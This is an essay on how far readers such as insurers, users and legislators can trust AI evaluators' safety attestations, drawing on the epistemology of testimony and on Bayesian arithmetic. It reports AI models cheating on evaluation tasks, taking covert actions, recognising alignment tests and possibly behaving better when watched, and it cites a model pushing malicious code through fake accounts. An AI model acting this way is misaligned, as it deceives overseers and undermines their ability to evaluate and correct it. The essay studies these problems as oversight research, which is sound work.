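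Coady objects to Hume that each of us knows of other people's checks only through testimony, which applies the same regress to testimony as a whole. Fricker agrees that nobody could justify trust in all testimony from outside it, but she thinks nobody has to. Everyone learns a language and a picture of the world by trusting others as a child, and Fricker sees no point in setting all of that aside and rebuilding it. She asks whether a hearer, given everything else the hearer believes, can find grounds for trusting one particular speaker without relying on that speaker's word. Often the hearer can. If a friend says he has a puppy, the hearer can go and see it, and after a few such visits she has a good reason to believe him about pets.

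This answers Coady, but it leaves open how strict the requirement is for attestations. The Encyclopedia's wording excludes reasons that ultimately rest on anyone's testimony. Fricker excludes only the testimony of the speaker being assessed, so the insurer may use what METR and the institute think of Apollo, as long as she has some reason to trust them too. That makes checking feasible, but it means she has to trust more organisations. Under the stricter standard, she would have to do something like visiting the puppy, but an insurer can't observe catastrophic scheming directly.

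### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked what evidence a layperson could have for trusting one expert over another when the two disagree. Default trust can't help her choose, because she can't be entitled to believe both. Goldman wasn't defending reductionism, but his list of possible evidence is a good guide to what a reductionist's positive reasons might be. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes the alternative, having the layperson judge the disputed issue herself, as extremely unpromising, given how much the experts' training helps them.

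Goldman compared the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. In another of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You open your eyes and find that he is wearing a blindfold. An evaluator's access matters in the same way as the witness's line of sight, and readers can sometimes find out about it. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw chain of thought, whereas Apollo's sentence does not describe what access Apollo had.

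The first of Goldman's five sources of evidence is the experts' arguments. A layperson usually can't assess the premises, many of which are *esoteric*, Goldman's term for statements whose truth she can't determine. She will also struggle to judge whether the premises support the conclusion. But she may be able to judge how an expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never answers, she has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

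Evaluators rarely debate each other in public, so readers have fewer exchanges to judge by than Goldman imagined. But they can check whether an evaluator raises the obvious objection to its own result, as METR did when it explained that cheating had made its time-horizon estimates unreliable. Readers can follow that reasoning even if they can't run any of METR's tasks.

Agreement from other experts can be hard to find. Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming and SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, so neither could confirm the other's result. Even when two evaluators test for the same risk, Goldman's work shows that their agreement is further evidence only if the second was more likely to agree with the first when the first was right than when it was wrong.

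Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a university or professional body awards them to people who have mastered what it considers the right methods and facts. A reader can look up where an evaluator's staff trained, what they have published and which governments consult them. These credentials show ability in machine learning or biology, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can predict a model's behaviour in use. Goldman mentions a similar worry about mental health professionals, whose expertise the psychologist Robyn Dawes questioned despite their many qualifications.

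A reader can often discover an evaluator's interests too, and Goldman counts these among the easier things for a layperson to learn. The reader can look into who paid for the work, who could approve the text, and whether the evaluator hopes to be invited back. Deciding how much any of this should lower the reader's trust requires a separate argument.

### How long a track record would have to be

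The last item on Goldman's list, an expert's record of past success, may be a layperson's best evidence. She can sometimes check that record without understanding the subject because, as Goldman observed, a question can be beyond her at one time and easy at another. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, people who don't know how to repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after a repair.

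Suppose that an evaluator has the same chance *p* of being right in each verdict, that the verdicts are independent, and that someone has since established whether each was right. The chance of *n* correct verdicts in a row is then *pⁿ*. An evaluator who is right 95% of the time has a 5.1% chance of getting 58 in a row and a 4.8% chance of getting 59. So if an evaluator has made 59 checked verdicts without an error, a reader can be 95% confident that it is right at least 95% of the time, in the sense that any evaluator below that standard would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record.

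To be 95% confident that an evaluator is right at least 99% of the time, a reductionist would need to check 299 verdicts and find no errors (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). To be equally confident that the evaluator is right at least 95% of the time, she would need 59 verdicts with no errors, or 93 with one error. Ten correct verdicts out of ten support only the claim that the evaluator is right at least 74% of the time.

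Even a long record of correct verdicts may be weak evidence of skill. Goldman's examples of expertise mostly involve questions with an enormous number of possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the moon, and nobody gets those right by luck. An evaluator of an AI system often chooses between only two verdicts. If one model in a hundred were dangerous, an evaluator who approved every model without testing it would have a 55% chance of 59 correct verdicts in a row (0.99⁵⁹).

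A reader who wants protection from dangerous models should therefore ask what share of them the evaluator catches. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 95%, she would need a record of 59 models that were actually dangerous, with a warning about every one. If one model in five is dangerous, the evaluator would have to test about 295 models to find 59 dangerous ones.

Few such records exist, because hardly anyone establishes whether a verdict was right. The most specific findings about GPT-5.6 Sol are the easiest to check. To test the UK institute's finding about the cybersecurity safeguards, another team could try to get round them in the same version of the model. Later events could publicly disprove METR's conclusion that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. But Apollo wrote that it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk, and even a catastrophe would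 not disprove that statement.

If a reader treats Apollo's sentence as a prediction that nothing terrible will happen, a year without disaster does little to confirm it. A model might be inclined to scheme but never get a good opportunity, or the developer might replace it within months. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing a visible disaster in any year. Then 98% of dangerous models will cause no visible disaster in their first year, and neither will any of the safe ones. Warnings are also hard to check, because if the developer responds by fixing the fault or holding back the model, nobody finds out what would have happened without the warning.

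The calculation also assumes that verdicts are independent and equally difficult to reach. An evaluator who tests successive models from one developer with the same faulty scenario will make the same mistake each time, so ten such verdicts may provide little more evidence than one. Michaelian also worries about track records in general, because we tend to credit a speaker for accuracy that came from the circumstances. If the UK institute had a good record on models whose full chain of thought it could read, that record would be a poor guide to how well it would do without such access.

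Goldman thought that a few well-tested experts could support trust in many others, because they can train people and assess their colleagues' competence. AI evaluators might gain credibility this way from fields where mistakes show up sooner. A team's long history of finding real flaws in ordinary software is good evidence that it can break a model's safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise scheming.

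### Checks that take an afternoon

Even if an evaluator has no track record, a layperson can do some easy checks. Several meet even the strict standard, because she can inspect the evaluator's documents without taking the evaluator's word for anything.

If the evaluator has published one of its tests, someone with a paid account and a little technical skill can run it on the released model. A score close to the published one is evidence that the evaluator ran the test competently and reported it honestly. A different score is weaker evidence against the evaluator, because the released model may not be the checkpoint it tested. The check is also limited because an evaluator knows which tests outsiders can repeat and has good reason to be careful with those.

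She can also pick one claim and trace it as far as she can, to the model version, the date, the number of runs and the definition of each important word, and write to the evaluator about any details she can't find. Picking the claim at random is better than choosing the easiest one. Checking one claim will usually miss a problem that affects only part of a report. If 4 of a report's 20 claims are wrong, one random check has a 20% chance of finding an error, while five have a 72% chance. Several readers could usefully share the work.

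Comparing an evaluator's stated limits with its conclusion requires no technical skill. A reader can list every limitation in the report and check whether the conclusion is qualified to reflect it. If the evaluator had four days with an early checkpoint and still concludes that the released product is safe, the conclusion claims more than the testing supports. Apollo's sentence does fairly well here, because it claims only a failure to find evidence and names a basis for comparison. But an evaluator can match its wording to its limits and still have run poor tests.

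Finally, she can look for past findings that the developer would not have liked. An evaluator who has never published one may have tested only good models, or may be unable or unwilling to find fault. The UK institute's success against GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, METR's report of cheating and Apollo's sabotage scores for GPT-5.3 Codex show that all three can reach unwelcome results and sometimes get them published, though a reader can't see any that went unpublished.

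Together, the four checks would give an insurer some positive reasons to think that an evaluator is careful and candid, and none of those reasons would rest entirely on somebody's word. The checks would not show that the evaluator's tests can detect the danger in question, which is the part of competence that matters most on Fricker's view.

### Is this too much to ask?

Critics of reductionism say it implies that people are justified in believing far less than they obviously are. Three-year-olds, for example, learn from their parents without having checked their parents' record. Goldman tentatively suggests that children may have more evidence than this objection assumes. The first statements they hear are mostly about things in view, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, and a child can see that the speaker is looking at the same thing. The child might well conclude that people usually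 talk about what they know.

Adults also pose a problem for reductionism. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Tim Kenyon replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that she can draw on other information about the situation.

A third objection comes from psychology. Fricker thought that insincere speakers often give themselves away and that hearers can pick up the signs. Graham's *Deception detection research* describes an analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo of 206 studies, in which 24,483 people judged whether messages were honest. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Police officers and other professionals did about as well as students, and people who were confident in their judgments were no more accurate. Written messages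 were no easier to judge than recorded ones, so putting an attestation in writing doesn't make it easier to judge.

Michaelian explains why watching for lies adds so little. On average, people judge 78% of honest statements honest, but they judge 65% of lies honest too. If half of all statements are lies, a statement they judge honest is honest 54% of the time. If nine statements in ten are honest, the same calculation gives 91.5%, but someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. In *Against Credibility* (2012), Joseph Shieber argues from evidence of this kind that it is untenable to require hearers to monitor a speaker's credibility.

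Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, replies that laboratory results don't show that people fail to detect lies in ordinary life, where they know a good deal about who is speaking and why. She considers a demanding condition for knowledge, under which a hearer must have a filter that would stop her from believing any false report she might easily meet. How good the filter has to be depends on the hearer's surroundings, and she hardly needs one where false reports are rare enough. Fricker thinks that even if people's filters turned out to be poor, the right response might be for speakers and hearers to do better. Graham answers that the studies include many lies told outside the laboratory, such as those of murderers under police questioning, and that people judge these no more accurately.

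Graham has the stronger argument about spotting liars by their manner, but the research covers only sincerity. It doesn't address Fricker's stricter demand that a hearer know something specific about a speaker's competence on difficult subjects, and that demand matters most for attestations. People also discover lies in ways other than by watching the speaker. Michaelian cites a study of how people had discovered real lies, in which third-party information played a part in 52% of cases and physical evidence in 31%, while the liar's behaviour alone was enough in about 2%. Most of the discoveries came well after the lie.

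Michaelian concludes that a belief based on testimony can become better supported over time. If a false statement would probably have been exposed by now, and this one hasn't been, the hearer has more reason to believe it than when she first heard it. An attestation could gain support in the same way between July and December, but only if somebody had enough access to the model during those months to find a mistake and was free to report it.

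The objection that reductionism asks too much is also less convincing for attestations than for hotels. It relies on our being sure that the traveller is justified, so we reject any theory that denies it. Nobody is as sure that a member of the public is justified in believing a one-sentence finding on catastrophic scheming. If reductionism implies that most such readers aren't yet justified, it may be right.

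### Sharing the work between reader and evaluator

Some philosophers try to combine the attractions of both camps. Fricker later excused young children from the need for positive reasons but kept it for adults. Jennifer Lackey's hybrid view requires the speaker to be reliable and the hearer to have some reasons that don't rest on testimony. Those reasons need only be strong enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. Because the speaker's reliability contributes to the justification, the hearer's reasons can be much weaker than a standard reductionist would require, and even a small child might have them.

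Someone reading an attestation can't assemble 59 settled verdicts, but she can see that the conclusion stays within the stated limits and that the evaluator has published unwelcome findings before. On Lackey's view, that could be enough on her part, provided that the evaluator's methods lead to true statements. A reader who knew nothing about the invented Frontier Assurance Institute would not be justified in believing it, even if it were excellent, because she would have contributed no reasons of her own.

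Suppose the insurer reads reports from two evaluators, does the same checks on each and finds nothing wrong with either. One evaluator has sound tests, and the other has a software fault that no outsider could detect. Lackey would say that the insurer is justified in believing the first report but not the second, even though the insurer can't tell them apart. A strict reductionist would find this odd, since the insurer was equally careful both times. Lackey can answer that careful reading cannot fix faulty software, and that fixing it is the evaluator's job.

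## How far should a favourable report change a belief, and do the stakes matter?

An insurer who has good reason to trust an evaluator still has to decide how much a favourable report should change her mind. If she already had strong evidence that a model was dangerous, she should still be worried after one favourable report. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the size of the change in her belief.

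### The arithmetic of a clean report

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer gives a new model a 20% chance of being dangerous before she reads anything (her prior). The evaluator has a 70% chance of raising an alarm if the model is dangerous (its detection rate) and a 5% chance if it is safe (its false-alarm rate). The evaluator publishes a clean report.

Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The evaluator would catch 140 of the dangerous ones and miss 60. It would clear 760 of the safe ones and wrongly raise an alarm about 40. Of its 820 clean reports, 60 would therefore be about dangerous models, or about 7.3%. After a clean report, the insurer should lower her estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 7.3%.

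Bayes' rule does the same calculation in one line:

odds of danger after the report = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety, so a prior of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this report if the model is dangerous, divided by the chance of getting it if the model is safe. For the clean report, that is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.079, or a 7.3% chance of danger. A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean the report was equally likely either way and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

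The ratio depends on the evaluator's tests and not on the reader's prior, so two people who disagree about how dangerous AI models tend to be can still agree about how strong a report is. If an evaluator published both of its rates, each reader could use them to update her own prior. Apollo's sentence about GPT-5.6 Sol includes neither rate, so readers have to guess them.

The table gives the chance of danger after a clean report, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%.

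| Chance of danger before the report | Detection rate 10% | 50% | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 19.1% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 48.6% | 34.5% | 24.0% | 5.0% |

A sceptic who starts at 50% and reads the same report as the insurer ends at 24%, still more worried than the insurer was before reading it. Neither has made a mistake. The false-alarm rate matters much less here. Raising it from 5% to 20% would increase the insurer's final figure only from 7.3% to 8.6%.

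### When finding nothing is evidence

How much a report of "no danger found" should change a belief depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a danger if there was one. With a detection rate of 10%, a clean report moves the insurer's estimate by less than one percentage point. With a detection rate of 5%, equal to the false-alarm rate, it shouldn't move her estimate at all. Detection rates can be low in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that when a red team, a group that searches a system for weaknesses, finds no risks, this does not mean the risks are low, because teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs.

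Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* describes an older case of the same kind. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. At the lowest dose they saw no significant increase in liver tumours among 50 female rats, which some scientists took as a sign that small doses are harmless. But if that dose gave cancer to one extra rat in every hundred, a group of 50 would still have a 60% chance of showing no extra cases (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The dose might have appeared safe only because the study was too small to detect the harm.

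Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to language models. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 or only one in 2,000. She tries 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set, and gets no harmful answers. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, which would lower the insurer's 20% only to about 16%. The same test is very informative about more common harms. To distinguish a rate of one in 100 from one in 200, 458 prompts without a harmful answer cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of what they were. But for harms rarer than about 14 in a million, even 100,000 such prompts can't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that no fixed set of prompts of realistic size can certify that such rare harms are absent, and that people should stop asking for bigger sets.

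*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests to argue that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming. Safety engineers usually support a claim of absence with several kinds of evidence, including formal analysis, operating experience and the reasons behind a design. Such evidence could justify a lower prior before testing begins, and the table shows how much that helps. How high evaluators' detection rates actually are is a separate question.

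### Alarms

If the evaluator had raised an alarm, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.70/0.05, or 14, and the insurer's estimate would have risen from 20% to 78%. The clean report changes her odds by a factor of only about 3. She should have expected this difference, because 82% of reports are clean and a likely result should change her estimate less than an unlikely one. The clean report lowers it by about 13 points, whereas an alarm would have raised it by about 58.

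An alarm generally carries more information than a clean report when the evaluator misses dangerous models more often than it raises false alarms about safe ones. This is probably true of most evaluators, because an alarm is easier to check before publication. An evaluator who sees a model sabotage its work can reread the transcript and repeat the run, but has no suspicious behaviour to check when a dangerous model did nothing wrong during the test. A clean report can carry more information if the test is extremely sensitive. For example, if a test detects 97% of dangerous models and raises false alarms about 5% of safe ones, a clean report changes the odds by a factor of 32 and an alarm by a factor of 19.

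Kaur finds a similar reversal when the question is how often harm occurs. For rates around one in 1,000, a single harmful answer among the 520 is stronger evidence than a clean result, but for rates around one in 100, the clean result is stronger. At the higher rate, a single harmful answer also counts in the model's favour, because the tester should have seen about five if one prompt in 100 produced harm. One reproduced example nearly settles whether a model can produce a certain output at all, while even many clean prompts are only weak evidence that it can't.

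Alarms lose this advantage when evaluators raise them too easily. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluations with very conservative assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. If the false-alarm rate in the base case were 40%, an alarm would raise the insurer's estimate from 20% to only 30%.

### A witness of unknown reliability

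So far the insurer has known the evaluator's detection rate, but real readers rarely do. Goldman has also defended a Bayesian account of testimony, arguing that someone who starts with accurate estimates of how reliable a report is, and updates by Bayes' rule, will probably end up closer to the truth. This holds on average in the base case. The insurer's estimate of the danger starts at 20%, and after the report it averages 57% for a dangerous model and 11% for a safe one.

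Fallis (2002), in *Goldman on probabilistic inference*, objects that accurate estimates of reliability are harder to get than they seem, and that being likely to end up closer to the truth, in Goldman's sense, is less valuable than it seems. Both objections matter for attestations. Suppose the insurer believes the detection rate is 70% when it is really 10%. If the model is dangerous, her estimate of the risk falls from 20% to an average of 14% after the report, so on average reading the report makes her less accurate than ignoring it. Even with accurate rates, the evaluator misses 30% of dangerous models. In those cases her estimate falls from 20% to 7.3%, further from the truth, and these are the cases in which a mistake does the most harm.

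Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a source whose reliability is uncertain. They assume that the source either always reports the truth or is no better than a randomiser, which gives a particular answer with a fixed probability whatever the facts are. A report then changes beliefs about both the world and the source.

Suppose the insurer keeps her 20% prior but thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator is reliable, and that an unreliable one would in effect toss a coin. After a clean report, her estimate of the danger falls to 7.7% and her trust in the evaluator rises from 50% to 62%, because the evaluator has said what she expected. After an alarm, her estimate of the danger rises to 43% and her trust falls to 29%, and both changes are reasonable.

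An alarm doesn't always reduce trust. If the insurer thinks that an unreliable evaluator would clear 90% of models without looking, an alarm raises her trust to 67%, since a rubber stamp would rarely produce one. In this model, a report makes the source more credible when it was likelier to come from a reliable source than from a randomiser. (A source with a reason to favour one answer needs separate treatment.)

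A second report can even undo some of the effect of the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated monitor looks for signs that a model schemes. The insurer gives the monitor a 30% chance of being reliable, and if it is unreliable, it flags nine tests in ten at random. A scheming model would show each sign 30% of the time, and a harmless model 5% of the time. The first flag raises the chance of scheming from 20% to 21.8%, but a second flag, for a different sign, lowers it to 20.7%. This happens because a monitor that flags nearly everything is much more likely to produce both flags than a reliable one, so the insurer's trust in the monitor falls from 30% to about 1%.

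Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people reason in this two-way manner. Participants were given either expected claims, such as that drinking plenty is one of the best remedies for a bad cough, or unexpected ones, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. People believed a claim more when it came from a reliable source, and they lowered their opinion of a source that made an unexpected claim.

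Two reasonable readers can therefore come away from the same report with different levels of trust in the evaluator. Suppose both start by giving the evaluator an even chance of being reliable, but one thinks the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and the other thinks it has an 80% chance. After a clean report, the first puts the chance that the evaluator is reliable at 66%, and the second puts it at 29%. They will then read the evaluator's next report differently. Collins and colleagues also discuss a model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a hearer may come to treat a source as worse than random and take its reports as evidence of the opposite. In simulations, groups of such hearers typically split into opposing camps.

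The investor who trusted Apollo because it agreed with her is also more reasonable on the Bayesian model than on Fricker's view. If she already had reason to believe what Apollo reported, the agreement gives her some reason to trust its next report. But she can't use that extra trust to become still more confident about the present one, because the calculation already includes it.

### One belief, two decisions

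After the clean report in the base case, the insurer thinks there is a 7.3% chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose that using a safe model brings a benefit of 1 and using a dangerous one brings a loss of 10. The expected value of using the model is then 0.927 × 1 − 0.073 × 10, or about +0.2, so it is worth using. If the loss is 100, the expected value is about −6.4, and it is not worth using. The break-even point is a loss of about 12.7 times the benefit.

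Before the report, when the chance of danger was 20%, the break-even point was a loss of 4 times the benefit. Someone facing a loss of 10 times the benefit should have stayed away then, but now has reason to go ahead. Someone facing a loss of 100 times the benefit would need the chance of danger to fall below about 1%. Starting from 20%, and with the same false-alarm rate, that would require a detection rate of at least 96%.

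### Who decides how sure is sure enough?

Readers often want a verdict instead of a probability, so somebody has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists face this decision whenever they accept a hypothesis, because no hypothesis is ever completely certain, and that they can't make it without judging how bad a mistake would be. They should demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term from Carl Hempel.

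An evaluator takes this kind of risk whenever it decides what counts as an alarm. Suppose the evaluator in the base case lowers its threshold, so that it catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 25% of safe ones. After a clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous is now 3.2% instead of 7.3%, but fewer than half of the flagged models are dangerous. Douglas points out that, without a better test, a tester can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Apollo made such a choice when it decided how much extra risk would count as "substantially" higher, and readers of its sentence rely on that choice without knowing what it was.

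One objection is that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that anyone who states that the probability is 7% has still accepted the hypothesis that it is 7%. This reply seems to overlook that an evaluator could give a range or publish the raw counts. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they cannot in practice give advice without making value judgments.

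Douglas answers the objection better by arguing that inductive risk comes in long before anyone states a conclusion. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from the Dow study and counted different numbers of tumours. In the third review, which the paper industry requested, seven experts couldn't readily agree and settled the counts by majority vote. Counting borderline cases as cancer makes dioxins look more dangerous and leads to stricter rules, and leaving them out does the reverse. METR likewise had to decide how to count cheating in its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. It published the estimate both ways, which let readers see the choice, but a report may contain dozens of smaller choices that no outsider would notice.

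### Do the stakes change what a reader knows?

Rudner's argument concerns what a scientist should accept. Some philosophers go further and hold that whether a person knows something depends partly on her practical interests, including what is at stake for her. This view is usually called *pragmatic encroachment*, and Stanley (2005) defends it in *Knowledge and practical interests*.

*Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know* (Fantl and McGrath, 2014) begins with a case from the Victorian philosopher William Clifford. A shipowner talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants, and it sinks. Clifford thought him guilty, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Fantl and McGrath then imagine a visitor to a nautical museum who reads on a placard that a ship launched in 1877 is still seaworthy. The visitor seems to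 know that it is, but nobody would be justified in sending hundreds of people to sea on the basis of the placard alone. They conclude that a shipowner with only the visitor's evidence would not know that the ship is seaworthy, even though the visitor does.

Their argument relies on the claim that if you know something, your grounds for it are good enough for you to act on it. They support this by pointing out that it is odd to weigh a fact against the risk that it isn't a fact. It would be absurd for a shipowner to reason that his ship is seaworthy, that there is a serious risk it isn't, and that the risk matters more. If he takes the risk seriously, he should stop treating the ship's seaworthiness as something he knows.

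A one-sentence attestation is comparable to the placard. On the view that knowledge depends on the stakes, a student who reads that an evaluator cleared a model could know that the model is safe, while a hospital that reads the same sentence might not.

In a reply alongside Fantl and McGrath's essay, Baron Reed defends the older, purist view that knowledge depends only on things connected to truth, such as evidence and reliability. He imagines a quiz in which he wins a jelly bean for a correct answer and gets a horrible electric shock for a wrong one. Asked when Julius Caesar was born, he remembers that it was 100 BC but sensibly keeps quiet, though he still seems to know the answer. He then adds a second game, played at the same time, with $1,000 for a correct answer and a gentle slap on the wrist for a wrong one. He should answer in the second game but not in the first, so if knowledge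 depended on stakes, he would both know and not know Caesar's birth year at the same moment.

The insurer might decide on the same afternoon whether to draft letters with a model and whether to insure a hospital that relies on it. A purist can say that she has one estimate, 7.3%, and uses it for both decisions. A defender of encroachment has to say either that she knows the model is safe for drafting letters but doesn't know it is safe for the hospital, or that because of the larger decision she doesn't know it is safe for either purpose.

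Weatherson (2024) defends a version of encroachment in which long odds matter, and high stakes matter only because they usually bring long odds. His earlier paper *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism* gives the example of a man who could use his phone's map to find a shop. He is at most 95% sure that the map is right. Relying on it would save him a few seconds, but if it is wrong he will have to walk round several blocks, which is at least twenty times as bad. He should therefore check the map, even though almost nothing is at stake. Users of AI systems face similar choices. Looking up which version of GPT-5.6 Sol an evaluator tested takes a minute, and skipping it could lose them a good deal more than that.

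Purists seem to have the better account of attestations, because their view lets people with different stakes share one estimate of the evidence. But both sides agree in practice that the hospital shouldn't rely on the sentence just because the student may.

### Believing a report and acting on it

A reader can be almost certain that Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk and still think there is a 7.3% chance that the model is dangerous. Whether she should use the model is a separate question that depends on the stakes and her alternatives. Philosophers often use *acceptance* to mean treating a claim as a premise in a decision, regardless of how confident one is that it is true.

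The idea that stakes matter is very old. According to Weatherson's *Overture* (2024), Philo of Larissa, the last sceptical head of Plato's Academy, held that nobody knows anything, but that it can still be rational to go along with an impression if it is persuasive enough for what is at stake.

People can accept a claim, in the sense of planning as if it were true, without believing it, and they can believe it without accepting it. A hospital that gives a model a 30% chance of being dangerous after an alarm doesn't believe that it is dangerous, but may reasonably plan as if it were. A software team may believe that a model is safe and still keep it away from customers' passwords, because the precaution has little downside. Another option is to gather more evidence. Someone who would lose 10 times as much from a dangerous model as she would gain from a safe one should use the model after the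 clean report, with an expected gain of about 0.2 times that benefit. Yet a perfect further test, if one existed, would be worth up to 0.73 times the benefit to her, far more than she expects to gain by going ahead without it.

### A user, an insurer, a legislator and an employee

*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, gives each system an overall grade to help non-experts decide whether to release, buy or permit it. It also grades each hazard separately. An overall grade can summarise the evidence for everyone, but it can't include the right threshold for all three decisions, because the people making them lose different things when they are wrong.

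An ordinary user mostly risks a bad answer or some lost work, and she can stop using the model at any time. A clean report that leaves a 7.3% chance of danger may well be enough for her. But if the danger is that the model helps somebody make a weapon, or schemes against its developer, most of the harm would fall on other people. The risks and benefits to her alone could then justify using a model that nobody should use once the risks and benefits to everyone are counted.

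The insurer has an advantage over the others because she can price her doubt instead of deciding whether the model is safe. If a dangerous model would lead to a claim of £1 million, the clean report lowers the expected claim from £200,000 to about £73,000, and she can set the premium accordingly. Spreading the risk is harder, because her clients may all use the same model. A thousand policies on different models would lead to about 73 claims. If all thousand cover the same model, she will probably pay nothing, but she has a 7.3% chance of paying £1 billion.

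If a legislator made a rule permitting only models with clean reports, it would, in the base case, let through 760 safe models and 60 dangerous ones out of 1,000, and block 40 safe ones and 140 dangerous ones. Whether 60 is too many depends on how the legislator weighs harm to the public against the loss of useful products, and the people who would bear the harm have a claim to be heard on that. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and organisations focused on "AI safety" have taken over deciding how much risk is acceptable, and so subverted democratic processes. If this is right, a legislator who adopts an evaluator's verdict may also adopt a risk threshold that no public body chose.

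The developer's employee usually knows more than the other three. She may have seen an incident that never reached the evaluator, and if it puts her prior at 50%, the same clean report lowers it to 24%. Unlike the others, she may also be able to help the evaluator, for example by allowing another fortnight or sharing the model's full chain of thought, which could raise the detection rate before anyone has to rely on the result. Of the four, she is most like Clifford's shipowner, who could have had the ship inspected.

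## Are the tests good enough to support what evaluators conclude?

An evaluator with weak tests is like an honest, careful surveyor who inspects Clifford's ship with tools that can't reach the timbers below the waterline. He may miss rot there, so his report that he found none, though true, gives the shipowner little reason to think the ship has none.

Learning that a test is weak gives a reader reason to doubt that its results support the conclusion she drew from them, however trustworthy the evaluator is. She can give up that conclusion and still believe everything the evaluator said about its own work. Asking a second honest evaluator won't help her if it uses the same kind of test.

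### Models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and published the results in December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Apollo found a figure of 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the groups used different tests.

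How much this matters depends partly on the other 4% of runs. Suppose, as a worst case, that a dangerous model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and misbehaves in a tenth of the remaining runs. In 100 runs, about four would be informative, and the evaluator would have a 34% chance of seeing any misbehaviour. In 1,000 runs, about 40 would be informative, and the chance would be over 98%. Evaluators can therefore make up for some evaluation awareness by doing more runs, which is a good reason to publish how many they did. But more runs won't help if the only tests the model fails to recognise are ones that give it no reason to misbehave.

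Whether a test supports an evaluator's conclusion also depends on whether a model acts differently when it is aware of being tested. Apollo Research has revised its finding on this for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. In OpenAI's system card, Apollo reported that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions when it voiced awareness of being tested, as if it behaved better when watched. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes a second analysis with improved grading. Across all 3,110 samples, awareness still went with slightly fewer covert actions, but most individual scenarios showed no significant relationship.

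Pooling results from different scenarios can make models that are aware of being tested look better behaved, even if awareness changes nothing. This can happen if some scenarios look like ethics tests and offer little reason to cheat, while others look like ordinary work and offer more. Results also depend on how deception is defined. In one coding scenario, a stricter definition cut the rate from 57% to 2.1%. Apollo no longer regards the pooled result as clear evidence that awareness improved GPT-5's behaviour, but it still can't rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in use.

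Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2 with tools that read its internal states as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts, these readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. A clean test result can't settle the question because it fits both explanations equally well.

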